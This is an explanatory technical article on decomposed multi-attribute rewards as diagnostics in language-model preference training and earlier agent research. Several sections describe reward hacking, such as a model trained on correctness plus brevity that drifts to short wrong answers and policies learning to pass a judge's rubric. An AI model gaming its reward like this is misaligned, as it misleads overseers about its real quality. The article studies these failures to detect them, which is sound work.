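# Decomposed multi-attribute rewards as diagnostics during preference training

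## What a decomposed reward is and what it can show during training

In preference training, developers adjust a language model according to judgements about which of two responses is better. Most methods turn those judgements into a number, the reward, and train the model to produce responses that score higher. A decomposed reward is one that developers report as separate scores for several named attributes, such as helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. Training still maximises a single aggregate reward calculated from these scores. Developers can use the separate scores to see which attributes account for a rise in the aggregate and which have fallen while it rose.

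### From comparisons to a score

The training data is a large set of comparisons. For the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (*Llama 2*, 2023) asked annotators to write a prompt, read two responses from different variants of the model and choose the better one. Annotators also marked how much better it was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons this way.

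People cannot compare every response that a model produces during training, so developers fit a reward model to stand in for them. This is a second network, usually a language model with a new output layer, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula that also serves to rank sports teams from match results, connects scores to choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

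$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means making the annotators' choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winner of a pair and $y_l$ is the loser.

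Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt to every score changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that training should produce. So a raw score of 3.2 means nothing by itself, and a higher average on medical prompts than on cookery prompts need not mean that the medical answers are better. Curves over time are still meaningful if the same reward model scores every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one point in training) on the same prompts, because the added quantity cancels in the difference between checkpoints.

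### From a score to a trained policy

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the model in training is the policy, a rule that produces a response to a prompt. The usual objective is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution, in which the ideal policy assigns each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. A one-point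 advantage in reward thus multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and because the policy can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Touvron and colleagues also found that the penalty reduced cases where responses scored well with the reward model but badly with human evaluators. However, it limits only how far the policy moves, not in which direction, so a model can become noticeably more long-winded without moving very far.

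Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of responses to one prompt, gives each a reward $r_i$, and computes its advantage within the group as $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$. Training then makes responses above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. GRPO does not need the extra network that the older algorithm PPO uses to estimate expected reward. DeepSeek-R1 later applied GRPO at larger scale, and successors such as DAPO have changed how it limits each update and how it treats very long responses, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts.

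In basic GRPO one reward per response reaches the update. Component scores in a log beside it change nothing about what the policy learns.

### Why the score is only a proxy

Developers cannot compute what they want from a response. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the true objective as $r^{\star}$ and the reward actually used as $\tilde r$. They treat $\tilde r$ as a lossy compression of $r^{\star}$, in which many different behaviours get the same score. For example, a reward model may give the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated one that looks just as tidy.

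Some information is lost before any network is involved. Zeng and colleagues describe three annotators who each rank three answers consistently, but whose pooled votes form a cycle: two thirds prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. Giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce these preferences. Reward models also make errors. Touvron and colleagues' safety reward model picked the annotators' choice in 94% of the pairs with a "significantly better" response, but in only 55% of the pairs that annotators could barely separate.

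A proxy with such flaws can still track true quality well early in training, when the policy produces text similar to what the reward model was trained on, but it may not do so later. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the standard finding, due to Gao and colleagues, that true quality first rises and then falls as training on a learned reward moves the policy away from its starting point, and that the position of the peak depends on the size of the reward model, the KL coefficient and the amount of preference data.

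This is usually called reward hacking, but the term has come to cover different problems. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes between exploiting learned reward models, gaming visible tests, tampering with the environment in which code runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures, and warns against combining them into one rate. Two narrower terms are more useful for reading curves. Proxy exploitation means raising the optimised score without improving the quality it stands for, or while making that quality worse. A regression is a fall in an attribute from an earlier checkpoint, whatever its cause.

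The third version of the Llama 2 chat model was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems, but nothing suggests that it was exploiting the reward by rhyming badly. Touvron and colleagues had trained it only on samples from the previous version, and they suspected that it had forgotten the skill. The problem went away once they added the best samples from all earlier versions.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) describe runs in which exploitation and regression occur together. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the sum of two rewards, one for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and one for a response under 200 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Asked for the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21, a version trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens and got it right. The version trained on the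 sum gave only a wrong answer, eight tokens long. A short answer is easier to produce than a correct one, and a plain sum gives equal credit for either, so the policy drifted towards brevity while the total kept rising. Both rewards measured what they were supposed to measure, and the fault lay in adding them up. Someone watching only the total would have taken the run for a success, whereas plotting the two scores separately makes the collapse in correctness hard to miss.

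### Where the component scores come from

The most direct way to score each attribute is to train a separate reward model for it. Touvron and colleagues did this for helpfulness and safety because the two can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb may be helpful in a narrow sense but are unsafe. They gave annotators different guidelines for each attribute and trained one model on each, mixing in some data from the other attribute. Each model was more accurate than the other on its own attribute, but the difference was small on the safety pairs, where the safety model scored 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%. Training separate models therefore does not guarantee that their scores are independent measurements.

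It is cheaper to put several outputs, known as heads, on a single reward model, with one attribute to each head.

A judge works differently. It is a language model that developers prompt to score responses, often against explicit requirements, or criteria. The weighted list of criteria for a prompt is its rubric. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study, the judge returns 1 or 0 for each criterion $k$, depending on whether the criterion holds. Positive weights $w_k$ mark things a response should do and negative weights things it should avoid. With $g_k$ for the judge's verdict, the reward is

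$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

A medical question might have three criteria: naming the likely cause (weight 5), saying when to see a doctor (weight 3), and recommending a dose without knowing the patient's age (weight −2). A response that names the cause but doesn't say when to see a doctor earns 5 points, plus 2 for not recommending a dose, so it scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Grouping criteria by attribute gives one curve per attribute, and a reader can trace any point on a curve back to verdicts on particular sentences. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that the result is still a proxy, because the policy learns to pass the rubric as this judge applies it.

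When a program can check the response, a simple rule may supply a component of the reward. Zeng and colleagues quote a reproduction of DeepSeek-R1 that gave 1 for correct format and −1 for incorrect format. For the answer, it gave 2 if right, −1.5 if wrong and −2 if impossible to read.

Some preference training has no separate reward model to decompose. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the ideal-policy formula so that the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can fit the policy to the comparisons directly. This implicit reward is a single number per response, with no parts. Standard DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons and generates no responses during training. To plot attribute curves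 for a DPO run, the team therefore has to sample responses from successive checkpoints and have other reward models, judges or people score them. These scores never enter the training loss, so the policy is under no direct pressure to inflate them. They can still be inflated indirectly. If the annotators and the outside judge both favour long answers, the policy will learn to write longer answers from the comparisons and the judge will score them higher.

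### A worked example

Suppose a team trains an assistant on four component scores, each between 0 and 1, combined with fixed weights. Between two checkpoints, the average scores on the same prompts change as follows.

| Attribute | Weight | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Effect on the aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.12 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.03 |
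| Correctness | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Concision | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| **Aggregate** | | **0.69** | **0.76** | **+0.07** |

Judged by the aggregate alone, this is steady progress. The components show that all of the gain comes from helpfulness, while safety and concision have both regressed. If the safety score is the share of responses that pass a check, failures have doubled from one in ten to one in five, which lowered the aggregate by only 0.03. With the other three scores at their later values, the aggregate would still have risen as long as safety stayed above 0.57.

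The aggregate would also have been 0.76 if only helpfulness had changed, rising to 0.675. Most teams would much prefer that checkpoint, but they couldn't identify it from the total alone. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a general weakness of fixed weighted sums, in which different sets of scores can give the same total and training can drift towards whichever attributes are easiest to raise, even when every component is valid.

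Plotting the components does not remove that incentive. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* notes that several methods with multi-part rewards still train the policy to optimise one scalar combination, so the same over-optimisation can occur. The plots do let the team notice the trade and ask whether it meant to accept it. It may have, because if the earlier checkpoint refused too many harmless requests, some decline in the safety score could come with making the assistant better. The fall is a regression by definition, but the team cannot tell from the four scores whether it is also a symptom of exploitation.

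The changes in the scores also don't establish that the scores are valid. Helpfulness rose by 0.30 while concision fell by 0.20, which could happen because responses became longer to answer the question fully, or because the helpfulness score favours length. Correctness stayed level, which might mean that accuracy didn't change, that new errors offset new successes, or that the judge can't tell a right answer from a confident wrong one. To choose between these explanations, someone has to read responses from both checkpoints or bring in evidence from outside the reward.

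The table also leaves out some qualities. The later checkpoint may flatter its users more, or admit uncertainty less often, and all four scores could stay the same. Mahmoud and colleagues found a gap of this kind even after training with a strong judge. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the model from before training. The gains were mostly in completeness, while factual correctness, concision and relevance had declined.

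## How reward components were first used to explain and debug agents

Keeping the parts of a reward separate is an older idea than preference training. It comes from research on agents, programs that take one action after another in a game or simulated world and collect rewards as they go. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent out of sub-agents that each had their own reward function and learned separately. Each sub-agent estimated its own future reward for every available action, and a central arbitrator added up the estimates and took the action with the highest total.

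An arbitrator can choose better actions when sub-agents pass on their value estimates than when each only recommends an action. Suppose a driving agent can turn left, go straight or turn right. A sub-agent for speed values these at 10, 9 and 0, and a sub-agent for safety values them at 0, 9 and 10. If each recommended only its highest-valued action, the arbitrator would have to pick left or right, each worth 10 in total. With the estimates, it can add the values and choose to go straight, which is worth 18.

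### Splitting an action value into parts

The sub-agents' estimates are Q-values. The Q-value of an action $a$ in a state $s$ is the total reward to expect if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy $\pi$, counting later rewards for less:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a common setting, a reward ten steps away counts about 90% as much as an immediate one.

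A Q-value ranks actions but gives no reason for the ranking. An agent in a racing game may swerve to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle, an example from Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, and the total looks the same in both cases. When the reward is a weighted sum of components, $R = \sum_i w_i R_i$, the Q-value splits in the same way. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

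$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i R_i\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Each component can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the situation, but the components must be added together. A reward that multiplies them or takes their minimum does not split this way. Every term must also use the same policy $\pi$, a condition some early methods did not meet.

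### Why the learning rule matters

An agent learns Q-values from experience. After each action it moves its old estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. With a decomposed reward, each component $c$ has its own target,

$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the update assumes will follow. The choice of $a'$ determines what the component values mean.

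To speed up learning, Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the value of each reward component as if the next action would be the best one for that component alone. In one test, an agent had to collect five fruits placed at random among ten possible locations on a grid, and the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) had a separate head for each location. HRA did clearly better than the standard method, DQN, with an identical network, and it scored above human level on the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledged that acting on HRA's summed values does not in general produce the best policy for the original reward.

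The trouble is that HRA adds up the best results of policies that may be incompatible. The sum of the separate optima can never be lower than the best achievable total, and it is often higher:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_c Q_c^{\pi}(s,a) \ \le\ \sum_c \max_{\pi} Q_c^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Van Seijen and colleagues also tried a variant in which every head estimates its reward under a policy that acts at random. Those values add up exactly because all the heads evaluate the same policy. On the fruit task, this variant beat the version in which each head learned its own optimal policy.

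Juozapaitis and colleagues found a case in which HRA's assumption leads to both bad behaviour and a bad explanation. Cliffworld is a small grid with gold bars worth 10 each, treasures worth 1 and 15, cliffs with a penalty of 10, and a monster. An episode ends when the agent reaches a treasure, a cliff or the monster. In the cell directly below the treasure, the trained HRA agent kept moving right into a wall until time ran out.

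The component values explain this behaviour. Moving up would collect the treasure and end the episode. For each of the other three moves, HRA predicted a similar treasure reward, since the agent could still collect the treasure afterwards, and added a reward for gold. It calculated each component's value as if the agent would pursue that component's reward next. Instead, the agent hit the wall, which left it in the same cell with the same values, so it made the same choice again. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step of delay reduced the treasure's value by only 1%, and the predicted gold reward more than made up for that.

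SARSA, the rule in Russell and Zimdars's design, updates its value estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, so all the components describe the same policy. But that is the training policy, under which the agent sometimes acts at random to explore. Developers usually switch exploration off after training, so the values include accidents from exploration that no longer happen. Reducing exploration during training doesn't solve this, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

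Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore adapted an algorithm from multi-agent learning, which they call decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ). It finds the next action with the highest total value across all components, then uses that action to update every component. They proved that if the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state, each component converges to its true value under the optimal policy. The standard proof for Q-learning covers the total but not the components, because their updates meet its conditions only after a finite number of steps.

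| Method | Next action assumed for component $c$ | What the component value describes |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | Best for $c$ alone | The most $c$ could bring if nothing else counted |
| Decomposed SARSA | The one the agent takes, including random exploration | What $c$ brings under the training policy |
| drQ | Best for the total | What $c$ brings under the policy that maximises the total |

Because Cliffworld is small, the researchers could calculate the true component values of each learned policy and compare them with the estimates. The errors of the drQ and SARSA versions fell almost to zero, while HRA's stayed large. Even when an HRA agent plays well, its components may not describe what it goes on to do. Like drQ, a 2020 method called RD² uses the jointly best next action in its update. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares this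 update with HRA's, and the choice of next action is the main difference.

### Explaining a single choice

With sound component values, a developer can ask why an agent preferred one action to another. Juozapaitis and colleagues define the reward difference explanation as the list of differences

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2),$$

with one entry per component, which they display as a bar chart. A positive bar is a reason for $a_1$ and a negative bar is a reason for $a_2$. The reward that OpenAI used for its agent in the game Dota 2 has more than ten components, and a chart of that size is hard to take in. The minimal sufficient explanation cuts the list down to the reasons that settle the preference.

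Suppose the differences are +5, +3, −4 and −2. The disadvantages of $a_1$ total 6. The positive part of the explanation is the smallest set of positive differences whose sum exceeds this total. The 5 alone is too small, so the set is {5, 3}. The negative part shows why the positive part could not be smaller. Without its smallest member, the positive set sums to 8 − 3 = 5, and the negative part is the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs this 5. The 4 alone is too small, so the set is {4, 2}. The explanation here includes all four differences, so it is no shorter than the full list.

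If the first difference were +9, it alone would outweigh both disadvantages combined, so the positive set would be {9}. Removing its only member leaves a sum of zero, which either disadvantage exceeds, so the definition picks the larger one, {4}. The explanation would be that the agent chose $a_1$ because of the 9, despite the 4. Ties aside, a program can find the positive set by adding reasons from the largest down until their sum exceeds the total disadvantage.

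### Finding faults in an agent

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried these explanations on Lunar Lander, in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. The simulator gives 100 points for a safe landing and takes away 100 for a crash. It also deducts points for fuel use and adds shaping rewards, which are small rewards for partial progress such as staying upright, slowing down and getting closer to the pad. The drQ and SARSA agents learned to land consistently. Their explanations, unlike their landing record, showed that the shaping rewards governed almost every decision, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most.

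The HRA agent did not learn to land and ended up crashing almost deliberately. In one state shortly before a crash, it preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine, and the difference chart showed that this preference came from the penalties for fuel, speed and tilting that it would avoid by doing nothing. The components also revealed a numerical fault, because HRA predicted large positive values for some that can only be negative, such as the speed penalty. The researchers traced the error to Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the network's weights, which could push these estimates slightly above zero early in training. The error then grew because each estimate feeds into the next target. An impossible sign is easy to spot in a single component but not in a total that mixes bonuses and penalties, because the total can be positive or negative.

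*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues at Sony AI, 2022) turned this kind of inspection into a method for developers. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions such as engine thrust. In SAC, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates their Q-values. Training moves the actor towards actions with higher estimates. The paper's version, SAC-D, gives the critic one output per reward component, plus one for the bonus that SAC gives for varied behaviour, and the actor still learns from the sum of these outputs.

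Their first attempt performed much worse than SAC. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value, and taking the lower estimate separately for each component made the total too low. SAC-D instead takes every component from whichever critic has the lower total. The researchers also tried adding CAGrad, a method that stops large errors in one component from dominating the shared network. With both changes, the agent slightly outperformed SAC over eight environments but trained more slowly. On one walking task, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran 26.

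CAGrad helped most on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, where SAC-D without it did far worse than every other method. Episodes there rarely ended in failure, so the critic had few examples of these endings and made large errors on them. SAC may have avoided these errors because positive and negative components partly cancel in the total, which can make the total easier to predict than the components.

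Having the component values does not yet tell a developer which one drives the behaviour. Suppose one component is worth 100 whichever way the spacecraft steers, and another is worth 1 if it steers left and 3 if it steers right. The first makes up nearly all of the total, but the second decides the choice. MacGlashan and colleagues designed a metric, influence, to capture this. Ideally it would measure how far the best action moves when the designer removes a component and trains again. That is too expensive, so they compare the direction in which training would push the current action with and without the component:

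$$I_i(s) = \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{a} Q(s,a) - \nabla_{a} Q_{\neg i}(s,a) \big\|,$$

where $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total without component $i$ and $\lambda$ is a step size. Since the total is a sum, everything except component $i$ cancels and the expression reduces to $\lambda \|w_i \nabla_a Q_i\|$. This is the steepness of the weighted component around the chosen action. A large component that is almost flat across the available actions has almost no influence.

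On Lunar Lander, averaged over ten training runs, the landing reward had little influence early on, when agents hardly ever landed. The influence of crashing was strong at first, then declined. The shaping rewards for position, angle and speed stayed influential throughout, in line with what Juozapaitis and colleagues had seen with other algorithms.

Another check compared the critic's predicted value for each component with the reward the agent then collected. Near the end of an episode, all the predictions went flat, which was correct for most components but wrong for landing. The simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and nothing in the agent's observations changes in between, so the critic could not predict when the reward would come. No change to the reward would have fixed this. The researchers instead added an input that counts the time since the craft stopped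 moving. In newly trained value models, the correlation between predicted and actual landing returns over the last 25 steps rose from 0.52 to 0.996.

The most persuasive example comes from Bipedal Walker Hardcore, where a two-legged robot must cross obstacles. The reward includes a component for moving forward and a penalty for falling. Early in training, the penalty had much more influence than the forward reward, and predicted forward rewards were close to zero. An untrained robot falls far more often than it walks, so it can learn to stand still before it learns that walking earns reward. Based on this diagnosis, MacGlashan and colleagues cut the penalty's weight to 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1 over about a million training steps. This significantly improved forward progress over the first 200,000 steps across ten runs.

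These are demonstrations on familiar benchmarks, where SAC-D eventually finds good policies without such help. The researchers knew what good behaviour looked like and could choose examples that showed the method working. They did not measure how often developers would misdiagnose a problem using component plots, or how much time the plots save over trial and error.

### What people learn from component values

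In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested whether component displays help people other than their designers, in a laboratory study with 124 people who had no training in AI. Participants watched an agent playing a simple strategy game make 14 decisions about which fort, town or tank to attack. One group saw bars for the six components of the agent's predicted reward. A second saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game state that most affected the predictions. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

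At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for accuracy. People who had seen both displays scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, those who had seen reward bars scored higher than those who had not (p = 0.012), while the benefit of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

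The bars also showed that the agent predicted heavy losses from damaging friendly forts, even for many actions that attacked enemies, although the trained agent seemed never to attack a friend if it had another option. Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, an earlier account of the same experiment, traced this fault to SARSA. The predictions still reflected random attacks on friends that the agent had made while exploring during training. Juozapaitis and colleagues describe the same weakness in SARSA's values. Only eight participants pointed out the problem. All eight had seen the reward bars, but most participants who saw the bars did not mention it.

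Before each decision, participants also had to guess what the agent would attack. Their accuracy varied widely between decisions. In the three situations with an enemy tank, both groups with reward bars predicted better than both groups without them, apparently because they had learned from the bars that the agent gave little weight to tanks. At another decision, everyone who had only the reward bars guessed wrong. At three others, participants with both displays did worst and those with neither did best. Participants with reward bars also reported more mental effort (p = 0.007). Those with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

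*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) found a clearer benefit on a narrower task. The researchers trained driving agents to prioritize different things, such as speed, changing lanes or keeping to the right, and Pac-Man agents to prioritize different targets. Online participants, 127 for driving and 159 for Pac-Man after screening, judged which of two reward components an agent prioritized. Some saw bars of component values for selected moments, and others saw short videos without bars. The researchers picked the moments either at random or by how much the agent's choice mattered.

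The bars improved accuracy in both games. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, a difference that is hard to see in its behaviour. Participants with bars identified its priorities 44% or 55% of the time, depending on how the researchers had selected the moments, compared with 18% or 26% for those without bars. Selecting important moments helped only in Pac-Man, and combining it with the bars was no better overall than the bars alone. Participants with bars were no more confident or satisfied than those who had watched videos of important moments, so asking staff which dashboard they like might not show which one works.

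Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well, since the task was to identify the priorities that the bars displayed. They also trained their agents with HRA. An HRA agent chooses actions by adding up its component values, so the bars accurately showed how it reached a decision. But they did not necessarily predict the rewards it would later collect well, as the imaginary gold in Cliffworld shows. People's success at reading an agent's priorities is therefore weak evidence that they could use the same bars to predict its behaviour. Neither study asked developers to find and fix a problem during training.

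### What carries over to language models

Research on explaining agents has grown a great deal since then. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and treats reward decomposition as a way to explain a single action, whereas someone training a language model usually wants to know how the whole policy is changing. The reward in language model training also differs in that it is usually given once, as a score for the complete response.

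In that case the prompt is the state and the response is the only action. Nothing follows the response, so its Q-value for each component is its score on that component, and HRA and drQ become equivalent. The average component scores of a checkpoint's responses describe what that checkpoint does, without any assumption about future actions. However, HRA's mistake can recur in planning. If one model trained only for safety reaches 0.95 on safety and another trained only for helpfulness reaches 0.90 on helpfulness, a single model may not be able to reach both. The original problem also returns in full when a language model performs a multi-step task, collects rewards along the way and learns from a critic with one output per component.

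Reward differences apply directly to preference training. Subtracting the weighted component scores of two responses to the same prompt shows why one has the higher reward, and the table of two checkpoints in the previous section does the same with averages. Minimal explanations are riskier here because they can leave out regressions that a team is looking for. For that table, the minimal explanation is that the gain in helpfulness outweighed the fall in safety. It omits the fall in concision because the same checkpoint has the higher average reward with or without it.

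The influence metric can't be applied directly to text models trained with GRPO, because it needs a Q-function and actions that can change by small amounts. GRPO has no critic, and text is discrete. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the link between component predictions and decisions is weaker in any method that learns from observed returns. The reasoning behind the metric still applies, because a component that gives every response in a GRPO group the same score cancels out when the responses are compared, however large that score is.

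They also warn against reading too much into a change of weights, because component values describe the policy that training has produced. Applying new weights to an old checkpoint's logged scores gives a correct new total for that checkpoint, but it doesn't predict what the policy would do after training on those weights.

The biggest difference is the source of the component rewards. The Lunar Lander simulator calculates its crash penalty from the crash itself, so when a component value looked wrong, the researchers could look for the fault in the learning algorithm or the agent's inputs. A language model's safety score comes from a reward model or a judge, which can be wrong about the response. The drQ proof guarantees that component values correctly sum the component rewards over time. When each component is scored only once per response, there is nothing to sum, and the uncertain step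 is the scoring itself.

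## Choosing attributes and building the scores

A simulator can calculate each reward component exactly, but a team training a language model has to base its component scores on judgement. The team must choose the attributes, who rates them and on what scale, and whether to train one reward model or several on the ratings. These choices limit what the team can later learn from the score curves.

### Separate models for helpfulness and safety

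Meta made both of Llama 2's reward models from checkpoints of the chat model, because a reward model that knew different things from the policy might have favoured invented facts. Meta also used the annotators' four-step scale by adding a margin $m$ to the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

The margin is larger when the annotator called the winner "significantly better", so training pushes those two scores further apart. The safety model was trained on about 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data, because the helpfulness comparisons improved its accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe. Among safe responses, a higher safety score may therefore partly reflect helpfulness.

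For reinforcement learning, Meta combined the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$ with a switch:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt carries a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The combined score is the safety score if the prompt is tagged or the safety score is below the threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Suppose a response to an untagged prompt scores 0.90 for helpfulness. If its safety score rises from 0.14 to 0.16, crossing the threshold, the combined score jumps from 0.14 to 0.90, but a further rise to 0.95 doesn't change it. Safety could also fall from 0.95 to 0.16 without lowering the reward. Only a separate safety curve would show that fall, so it makes sense to log both scores on every prompt, even when one doesn't affect the combined score.

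The threshold also misses many unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but they included only 55% of all the unsafe responses. Before training on the combined score, Meta reversed the sigmoid that keeps it between 0 and 1 and standardised the result, so the logged score was no longer on the scale of either reward model.

### Five attributes, rated from 0 to 4

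A single helpfulness score gives no reason for a high or low value. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, worried that models trained on plain preferences learn to favour length over substance. Their team at NVIDIA had annotators rate 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- **Helpfulness:** how helpful the response is overall.
- **Correctness:** whether it includes all the pertinent facts, without errors.
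- **Coherence:** how consistent and clear it is.
- **Complexity:** how much expertise someone would need to write it.
- **Verbosity:** how much detail it includes.

These definitions affect how to read a curve. Correctness can fall because a response leaves out a fact, even if everything in it is true. The catalogue page for a later reward model, NVIDIA's *nemotron 4 340b reward*, defines verbosity relative to what the prompt asks for, so 300 words may be verbose when the prompt asks for a date but terse when it asks for an essay. For complexity and verbosity, neither higher nor lower scores are always better. When the NVIDIA team later steered a model towards chosen ratings, asking for 2 on both worked better than asking for 4. A plot of either attribute therefore needs a target range to show whether a fall is an improvement.

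The list has no safety attribute, and Wang, Dong and colleagues did not present it as complete. An earlier dataset, Open Assistant, had ratings for creativity and humour, which can improve a story but don't help with text classification.

Annotators rated each response independently, so ten responses need only ten ratings, whereas comparing every pair would take 45 comparisons. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model with five outputs to predict the ratings by minimising the squared error. They argue that a 4 from this model is better than a 2 even if the two responses answer different prompts, which is not true of Bradley-Terry scores. Comparing scores across prompts depends, however, on annotators using the scale in the same way for a poem as for a tax question.

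Agreement between annotators shows how reliable the ratings for an attribute are. HelpSteer had one annotator per response, while HelpSteer2 had at least three, from a pool of about 1,000 people in the United States. HelpSteer2 measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when annotators agree perfectly. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 after the researchers clarified the guidelines and removed about half of all annotations. Some of this rise comes from the filtering, because they removed annotations that disagreed. Agreement remained much lower for verbosity (0.55), coherence (0.43) and complexity (0.43), so the heads for these attributes were trained on noisier labels.

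Better data seems to have made a large difference. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, Llama 3 70B scored 66.1% after training on HelpSteer and 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2. The responses in HelpSteer2 also came from stronger and more varied models, so the improvement can't all be due to the extra annotators. The stronger models' responses averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, which left little difference to measure. Correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94, so the two scores may measure the same thing.

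To train policies, the team used a fixed sum:

$$R = 0.65\,r_{\text{helpfulness}} + 0.8\,r_{\text{correctness}} + 0.45\,r_{\text{coherence}}.$$

They chose these weights because they best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench prompts. Complexity and verbosity have zero weight, but the reward model still scores them, so a team can monitor them for side effects. In the PPO run, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell from 0.603 to 0.563 even though correctness had the largest weight. The researchers suspected this happened because the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format of this test.

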